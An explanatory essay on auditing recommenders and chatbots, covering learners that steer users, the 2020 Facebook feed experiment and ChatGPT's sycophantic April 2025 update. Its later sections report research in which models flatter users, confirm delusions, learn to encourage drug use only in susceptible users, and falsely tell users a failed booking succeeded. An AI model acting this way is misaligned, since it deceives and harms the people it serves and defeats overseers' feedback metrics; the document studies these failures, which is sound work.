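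Errors in measuring preferences can hide a group's taste. Haupt models a minority and a majority who like different content, and a recommender that is meant to show all users what they like but has only a noisy signal of who belongs to which group. If there are 1,000 people, 100 of them in the minority, and the signal is right 80% of the time, it labels 80 minority members and 180 majority members as "minority". Most of these 260 people prefer the majority's content, so the recommender does best by showing that content to everyone. The log then contains no clicks on minority content, which could easily look like a lack of demand.

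Noise can also increase the number of people who see minority content. Haupt proves that this number can range from zero to twice the size of the minority, depending on the kind of error. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, more noise means fewer people see minority content. The paper also states a theorem that symmetric errors can never push the share of people shown minority content above the minority's share of the population, but the theorem fails in the following example. Suppose there are 100 minority members and 900 majority members, and the signal is right 95% of the time for both groups. It labels 95 minority members and 45 majority members as "minority", so the recommender shows minority content to 140 people instead of 100.

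### Training that rewards changing the user

A recommender can improve its score by learning (predicting users better) or by steering (making them easier to predict). Hardt and colleagues separate the two by splitting a model's performative risk. If $R(\phi,\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on data collected while model $\phi$ was running, then

$$PR(\theta) = R(\phi,\theta) + \big[R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\big]$$

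Learning from old data reduces the first term, and steering reduces the bracketed term, which is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on people. The paper proves that a platform's performative power limits how much the platform can gain from steering.

Whether training on past clicks rules out steering depends on the rest of the training process. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with a small test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A learner has to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. The learner can accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

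Ordinary training passed the test because each update depended only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to guess high made its own later predictions easier, so it scored well and the process copied it. Large populations often failed the test, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

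Another test showed that this can happen without such a selection step. In each round the learner could cooperate, which reduced its reward by half a point in that round and raised it by one point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. But with Q-learning, a standard method, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so the reward from earlier cooperation arrived while it was cooperating again, and Q-learning attributed that reward to the current action.

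Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Its simulated users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and they came back less often if they disliked it. Adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations change people, it shows how a training method can exploit such an effect but not how strong the effect is in real life.

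Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner did to make the future easier would benefit another. This mostly worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation. They add that the same problem can arise wherever developers train a system on human feedback, which would include ratings of chatbots.

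Companies can create this kind of selection with ordinary training methods. Hardt and colleagues count choosing a model by A/B test as optimising its effect on people. A company that tries 20 recommenders for three months and keeps the one with the most viewing time may therefore select the one that changed its users most, even if it trained all 20 only on past clicks.

### How much is the users' own choice?

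Many researchers think people mostly watch what they already wanted to watch. Earlier studies of YouTube users' browsing histories found that, on average, people did not watch more radical videos over time or during long sessions. Their YouTube viewing also closely matched what they read and watched elsewhere. But a browsing history does not show what someone would have watched without recommendations.

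Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to make that comparison. They took the histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each user, four bots first watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules:

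- watch the first video in the sidebar
- watch a random video from the sidebar
- watch a random video from the homepage

On average, the three rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for users with centrist tastes and grew with the amount of far-right content in the user's history. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a moderate user had watched. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had nearly disappeared from the sidebar, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

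Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' own preferences mainly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates their viewing. They have good evidence that in early 2023, following YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, lead heavy partisans to more extreme videos than the ones they chose themselves. But the study covered only desktop users, and its bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, so the result does not show whether earlier accusations were right.

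The experiment cannot show where the users' preferences came from. It defines preference as the difference between what the person watched and what the rule-following bot watched:

$$\text{preference} = \text{partisanship of the person's videos} - \text{partisanship of the bot's videos}$$

But the people whose histories the bots copied had already used YouTube with its recommendations. If those recommendations had raised someone's interest in topic A from 30% to 50%, the bot would start with a history that reflected the 50%, and the study would count all of that interest as the person's own. A bot also has no tastes that the next 60 videos could change.

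Experiments with people can test this more directly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes a realistic imitation of YouTube in which participants watched up to five political videos. After each video, some participants got four suggestions mostly from the same political side, and others got two from each side. The effects on their attitudes were limited. This supports the view that tastes are hard to change in one sitting, but does not exclude slower change over months. Longer experiments with real accounts usually need the platform's cooperation, as in the Facebook study of 2020.

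A feed can also lean one way for reasons unrelated to its user's choices. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in what TikTok recommended to bots. To check whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew, the researchers modelled what the bots would have seen if recommendations depended only on figures such as views, likes and followers. This kind of audit measures what the platform offers but not how people respond to it.

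### Estimates from ordinary logs

Randomised experiments are not always possible, and outside investigators often cannot run them. Ordinary logs are hard to use instead because a recommender gives different suggestions to people who already behave differently. If its suggestions depend entirely on past viewing, people with the same history get the same suggestions, so the logs cannot be used to compare how similar people respond to different ones.

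Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, found a way around this that relies on outside events. They model a user's viewing $x_t$ in week $t$ and the platform's recommendations $u_t$ as

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t \qquad\qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

Here $\xi_t$ is an outside shock, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that makes people watch Bitcoin videos. The function $g$ is the effect of last week's recommendations on this week's viewing, which the investigator wants to know. The term $r(u_{t-1})$ means that the platform adjusts its recommendations gradually.

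Suppose Ann and Ben both watched five hours of Bitcoin videos last week, but the week before, Ann had watched ten hours and Ben none. Because the platform adjusts gradually, it recommended eight Bitcoin videos to Ann last week and four to Ben. If people like Ann watch two hours more this week than people like Ben, the estimated effect of each of the four extra recommendations is half an hour of viewing. The method requires shocks in two successive weeks, because the first makes the recommendations differ and the second brings viewing back to the same level.

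The weak point is the assumption that what happened the week before last affects this week only through what happened last week. If Ann has a lasting interest in Bitcoin that one week's viewing doesn't reveal, she would have watched more anyway, and the method would wrongly attribute that extra viewing to the recommender. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding long-term habits to the description of each user, which helps if the platform has recorded the right ones. The method also assumes that the effects of past viewing and of recommendations simply add up.

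Some audits check whether different records agree, rather than trying to estimate causes. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) proposes comparing what users say they want, what the platform recommended and what they clicked on, and applies this to six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks.

For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. The figure was still 62% when Park shuffled the stated interests between users, so much of the agreement could be due to chance. Only 11.29% of the comparable clicks were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day, compared with 9.13% for a list drawn from all the articles the app recommended that day. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, especially the headlines.

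Clicks were also less varied than recommendations. The most common category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks. Part of this gap arises because people click on far fewer articles than the app recommends, and a small sample usually covers fewer categories. To account for this, Park compared each user's clicks with a random sample of the same number of that user's recommendations. Among the 251 users with enough data, the top category's share was still about 7 percentage points higher in the clicks.

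With these figures, an operator can avoid treating varied recommendations as proof of varied reading. The figures can't show what the recommender caused, and Park does not claim they do. The logs record which lists the app generated, but not whether the user saw them or whether the click came first.

### Clicks meant for the algorithm

All of these methods treat a click as a reaction to the item. But people who know that a platform is profiling them may click, or avoid clicking, to influence what it shows them later. Someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want a week of similar songs.

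Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player built for the experiment. After a warm-up session, each participant was given one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their taste and listened to more songs. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The researchers controlled which songs the player recommended, so different recommendations do not explain the result.

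Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Cen and colleagues told only half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This half behaved differently on almost every measure, as one would expect if people were trying to get better recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants described doing similar things on real platforms, such as browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

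A platform can therefore get more likes by telling users that likes matter, even if it recommends the same songs and nobody enjoys them more. The same problem affects the test for telling a created taste from a discovered one. If users of the new recommender have noticed that it reacts strongly to every click, they may avoid clicking the test articles on topic A to keep similar articles out of their feed. Their click rate would then understate how much their interest had grown.

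## The Facebook election experiment of 2020: an audit whose comparison group changed

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with outside academics on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Meta said neither it nor its researchers could restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to assess the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

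### Three months without the algorithm

Andrew Guess and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *Science* in July 2023. In August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of US adults' Facebook and Instagram feeds. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of participants saw the newest posts first, and a control group kept the ordinary algorithmic feed.

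The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms than the control group, which kept the algorithmic feed, and liked, shared and commented less. On Facebook, the chronological group saw about half as much uncivil content, but a larger share of what they saw came from untrustworthy sources. The control group's share was 40.9% lower. The surveys showed no significant difference in polarization, knowledge of the news or political participation.

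Many readers took this as good news about Facebook's algorithm, because it seemed to protect users from misinformation and removing it for three months did not make them less hostile to the other party.

### Sixty-three emergency measures

Before the election, Facebook employees prepared 63 "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of harmful posts in an emergency. One, the "virality circuit breaker", limited how far misinformation could spread through resharing. Another made news from credible sources more visible. The company used such measures during the experiment, and the *Science* paper did not report them.

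Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this had changed the control group. They used Meta's data on how often Facebook users viewed links to news articles to compare over a thousand news outlets across roughly a year. They counted an outlet as untrustworthy if the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check gave it a mixed, low or very low score for factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was around 24% lower than in the rest of the year. The results were similar with ratings from another company, NewsGuard.

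This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the emergency measures caused the fall, because people may have read different news after the election for other reasons. Bagchi and colleagues call the measures the likely cause and add that a surge in election misinformation might have hidden part of their effect. The published abstract of *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* overstates the evidence by presenting the effect on the control group as demonstrated.

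*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the Meta project whose co-authors include Guess and several Meta employees, both supports and complicates the criticism. The researchers tracked about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once. They date the first period of intense intervention from 9 October to 10 December, which covers about two-thirds of the experiment. The number of false posts with at least 100 reshares fell by about 90% between July and the start of December, and came close to zero just before Election Day. Much of the decline in these posts therefore came before the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured.

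González-Bailón and colleagues also write that, as far as they can tell, the rules for ranking the feed did not change significantly. They describe the emergency measures as mostly extra moderation on top of the ranking. If moderators delete a false post, it disappears from both groups' feeds, and the difference between the groups may stay about the same. If they only push it down the ranking, it becomes harder to find in the algorithmic feed but can keep its place in a chronological one, which would widen the difference.

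To settle this, researchers would need to know what each measure did and when it was in force, but Meta has not published that for most of the 63. Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) says the company kept many of the measures for more than a month after news outlets called the election, but the timeline that González-Bailón and colleagues pieced together from public sources puts the start of the rollback in late November. The academics among them asked Meta for more details and did not get them. Meta has said it was transparent with researchers about its actions during the study, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

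### Which algorithm did the experiment test?

Guess and colleagues replied that the comparison was valid for the period it covered, but accepted that the result might not generalise to other periods. They had warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. An editor of *Science* said that the paper did not need a correction, but that with another election coming the journal cared about how people cited it.

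The reply is right about the randomisation. Both groups lived through the same election on the same dates, and chance alone decided who was in which group. The dispute is about what the control group received. Let $\bar{Y}_C$ be the average outcome under the chronological feed, $\bar{Y}_E$ the average under the algorithmic feed with emergency measures, and $\bar{Y}_O$ the average that the ordinary algorithmic feed would have produced in the same months. Then

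$$\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y}_E = (\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y}_O) + (\bar{Y}_O - \bar{Y}_E)$$

The experiment measured the left-hand side of the equation. Most readers wanted to know the first term on the right, the difference between a chronological feed and Facebook's ordinary one. The last term is the effect of the emergency measures. Nobody in the experiment received the ordinary feed throughout, so the randomisation cannot separate these two terms.

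A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected this result. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the control group's share was 59.1, or 41% lower. If the measures cut the control group's share by 24% for the whole three months, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1/0.76), or 22% lower than in the chronological feed. If they had this effect only from 3 November, it would have been about 68, or 32% lower. Both estimates assume that the measures did not affect the chronological feed. They also mix two definitions of "untrustworthy", since Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them, not links to low-rated outlets. On these numbers, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

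The experiment still shows that in the autumn of 2020, people whom Meta moved to a chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content than people who stayed on the feed Facebook was running at the time. But the 40.9% figure does not apply to Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month.

The result on attitudes still holds, but with the same limitation. Three months of a chronological feed did not make people detectably less polarized than three months of the emergency feed, but the ordinary algorithm could still have been increasing polarization. If switching from the ordinary feed to a chronological one lowered polarization by one point, and the emergency measures also lowered it by one point, the experiment would find no difference. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment can't rule it out. Another study in the project, which cut posts from like-minded sources by about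 a third and found no effect on eight measures of attitudes, ran on the same dates and has the same limitation.

### People changed the feed, not the algorithm

Facebook employees and executives changed the system while researchers were studying it, whereas in the earlier cases the system's own output changed the data. The algorithm did not detect an experiment or adapt to one. There is also no sign that the company acted to influence the result. It had begun preparing for the election more than a year in advance and was afraid of spreading misinformation again, as it had in 2016.

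Still, the effect on the audit was the same as if somebody had intended it. Meta controlled the feed, held the records and decided when to intervene. Bagchi and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows it is under study could improve its algorithm for a few months and then change it back. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, says that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

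A dated list of changes would have helped even with the same experimental design. If the difference between the two groups had widened on the day a measure took effect, researchers could have attributed the increase to that measure, at least tentatively. Meta could also have kept a third random group on the ordinary feed, which would have answered the question directly. But that would have meant deliberately leaving some users without protections that the company thought they needed during a tense election. Doctors raise the same objection to withholding risk scores.

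### Reranking the feed in the user's browser

Since then, several groups have run experiments that don't need the platform's permission. They use browser extensions, like the one that rearranged volunteers' Google results. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that the extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, so the researchers can reorder them before the volunteer sees them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or inserted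 more of them at random positions. Each version had its own control group.

People who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But effects of similar size in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

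*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankings or to a control group. Some of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and others added news from credible sources or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together, the rankings lowered an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

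That effect is very small, but so is the effect of leaving Facebook altogether. In another of the 2020 studies, people whom Meta paid to deactivate their accounts for six weeks became 0.031 standard deviations less polarized, which was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. An experiment can easily miss effects of this size, so "no significant effect" in the 2020 studies is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it sounds.

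Users spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit under the new rankings and slightly more on X. They also reported somewhat worse experiences. Judging the rankings by time spent would have led to opposite conclusions on different platforms and would not have shown how the rankings affected polarization.

The main advantage of these experiments for auditing is that the researchers keep their own records. Stray and colleagues stored all 196 million items that participants, including the control group, saw in their algorithmic feeds. If Facebook had introduced emergency measures during the experiment, the researchers would still have been comparing their rankings with a changed feed, but they could have found the change by checking the control group's feeds.

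The method also has limits. Both experiments worked only in desktop browsers, and most of the second one's participants leaned towards the Democrats. An extension can only rearrange what the platform sends or add posts from elsewhere, and it can't see the posts that the platform left out. It also doesn't change the feeds of people outside the experiment. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards anger, both groups see those posts, and comparing the groups will not reveal the harm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials on social media rest on assumptions that easily fail when the question is about society as a whole.

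### Switching the algorithm on

The 2020 experiment took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could also test the opposite change. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

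People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and current affairs. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected polarization.

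Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off, so those accounts still appeared in the chronological feed. Something similar may have happened on Facebook, where the chronological group kept all the friends, pages and groups they had collected under the algorithm. In that case, the 2020 experiment would have missed any lasting effect even without emergency measures. But this explanation is uncertain, because the X users who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority of about a quarter and may have been easier to influence.

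### Access to platform data under European law

Researchers need a platform's own data to find out what it did in the past, because browser extensions and automated accounts can't recover that. This data has become scarcer. Bagchi and colleagues note that since 2022 Facebook has not updated the dataset they used, and that X and Reddit have also become less transparent.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for public data. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and data security and can then require the platform to provide the data. Applications for internal data opened on 29 October 2025.

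Conflict over access to public data goes back further. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get such data. In December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to provide researchers with public data.

A regulator's order could, in principle, produce the dated list of changes that was missing in 2020. But the research has to concern risks in the EU, so a study of an American election would not automatically qualify. A platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The law gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them assign users to different feeds, so anyone who wants to repeat the 2020 experiment inside Facebook's own app still needs Meta to run it.

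## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025: user approval as a safety signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had preferred in a randomised test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Unlike the academics who studied Facebook's feed, the company knew which version each group received. Its test correctly measured what users liked, which included the flattery, but OpenAI relied on that result to decide whether the update was fit to launch.

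Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The harm can go beyond excessive praise. According to OpenAI's main account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### The launch and the rollback

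OpenAI trains each new version of ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

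The offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of messages, generally looked good. So did the results of the A/B test that OpenAI then ran on a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for the A/B test. Users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day.

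Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions, and it relied on the metrics. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to specify.

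The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

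The earlier version, from late March, was also flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can miss a problem that grows a little with each update.

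*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account that followed, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let some users try new models early. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B test results were good.

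### How approval rises while answers get worse

Suppose 1,000 users each rate one answer, and every answer is either sound or flawed. A flawed answer might praise a bad business plan.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 100 | 200 |
| Thumbs-up rate for sound answers | 80% | 85% |
| Thumbs-up rate for flawed answers | 30% | 75% |
| Overall approval | 75% | 83% |
| Thumbs-downs on flawed answers | 70 | 50 |

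The new model gives twice as many flawed answers, yet its approval rises by 8 percentage points. Even the number of thumbs-downs on flawed answers falls, because the recording rate has dropped from 70% to 25%. If $f$ is the share of flawed answers, and $a_s$ and $a_f$ are the approval rates for sound and flawed ones, then

$$\text{approval} = (1-f)\,a_s + f\,a_f$$

Training on approval, like training the support bot on reopened tickets, can lower $f$ or merely raise $a_f$. Flattery raises $a_f$ and may well be easier to learn than better judgement. Lambert argues that when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on several rewards, its score rises on the simplest one.

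The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings. If a model learned in training to earn thumbs-ups through flattery, it will earn them the same way in the test, so the good test result does not independently confirm that the training worked. Choosing the most popular of several candidates selects for flattery again. Daily return visits have the same weakness as engagement measures in feeds, since people may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

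### Where the flattery came from

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

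Experiments show that people like being validated. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study of 2,405 people that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. Yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again.

What people report also depends on what they are asked. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) recounts an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. The third, an ordinary chatbot, had much the same effect as the validating one. A thumbs-up button probably captures enjoyment better than learning.

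The data that developers collect to train models show a weaker preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between answers. The share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

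For false moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection from recruited annotators in five countries. This fits AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion, quoted by Lambert, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove Schulman right, but his suggestion would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which come from the people who asked the questions.

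Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that models become sycophantic before they are trained on human preferences. They tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that removing user ratings would not remove sycophancy. But these models did not learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product, and knowing when sycophancy begins in training does not explain why ChatGPT became more sycophantic between March and April.

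### Ratings of conversations that mislead users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) shows how users rate conversations that could harm them. The researchers analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": a conversation could distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions.

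AI models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as routine technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential. For reality distortion, "severe" means the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In some of these conversations, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

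Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations among them.

To validate the classifier, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for disempowerment potential and four for related factors such as emotional attachment. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating for 74% of these 350 labels and came within one level for 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms, which matters because severe ratings are so rare. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations, and wrongly rating 1 in 3,000 of the others as severe would add 500. In a separate check, the first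 filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

The ratings came from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the sample average, and the pattern was consistent across subjects. Someone monitoring approval would have counted these conversations as better than average.

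Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Approval was well below average for conversations in which users had acted against their own values, but above average for those in which users had come to hold a false belief. People who regret a message know that something went wrong and can report it, whereas someone who now wrongly believes that colleagues are spying on them thinks the AI has helped.

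This contrast partly results from the method. The classifier identified harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and false beliefs partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", so the first group was likely to be less satisfied. Someone who followed bad advice and never regretted it would not appear in the first group. The contrast therefore shows that ratings follow what users believe happened, but it is weaker evidence of which kind of harm is worse.

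Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have given a thumbs-up because Claude wrote a useful letter, not because it confirmed a delusion. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The experiment in *Science* partly fills this gap by directly comparing flattering and less flattering AI, but it involved personal conflicts rather than delusions.

The people who give ratings may also change over time. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the rated sample during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. They raise the possibility that as models get better at ordinary tasks, fewer people send feedback about simple failures, so other conversations make up a larger share of the sample.

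### Harm aimed at a few users

An average rating can hide the fact that a model treats a small group of users badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced such a model in an early experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used another AI model to play its users. They trained the Llama model on the simulated users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

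In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated it sensibly, but 2% rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The information about these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so in a version of the setting that did not describe these users as gullible.

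In an invented example, 200 of a model's 10,000 users are susceptible. The other 9,800 approve of 80% of answers throughout. The 200 approve of 40% while the model gives them good advice and 90% once it encourages them. Overall approval rises from 79.2% to 80.2%, which appears on the dashboard as a small improvement. Reviewers who check a random sample will find harmful advice in about 2% of conversations, which may look tolerable, although the model gives it to every susceptible user. Separate figures for the two groups would expose the problem, but the overseer has to know which group to look for.

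With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then mixed safety examples into the training, which improved the benchmark scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When an AI judge removed bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

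The simulated users followed rules that made them exploitable, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find such people during training, not that any company's model has done so. Real groups of exploitable users can be much smaller than 2%. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If each user counted equally and all of these people switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, overall approval would rise by 0.07 percentage points.

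### What users do notice

User feedback is still worth collecting. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users can tell when code doesn't run or an answer ignores their question. Ratings are easy to collect and come from real use, which no fixed set of test messages fully reproduces. Users also exposed the problem with the April update within about two days, after OpenAI's own tests had failed to prevent the release.

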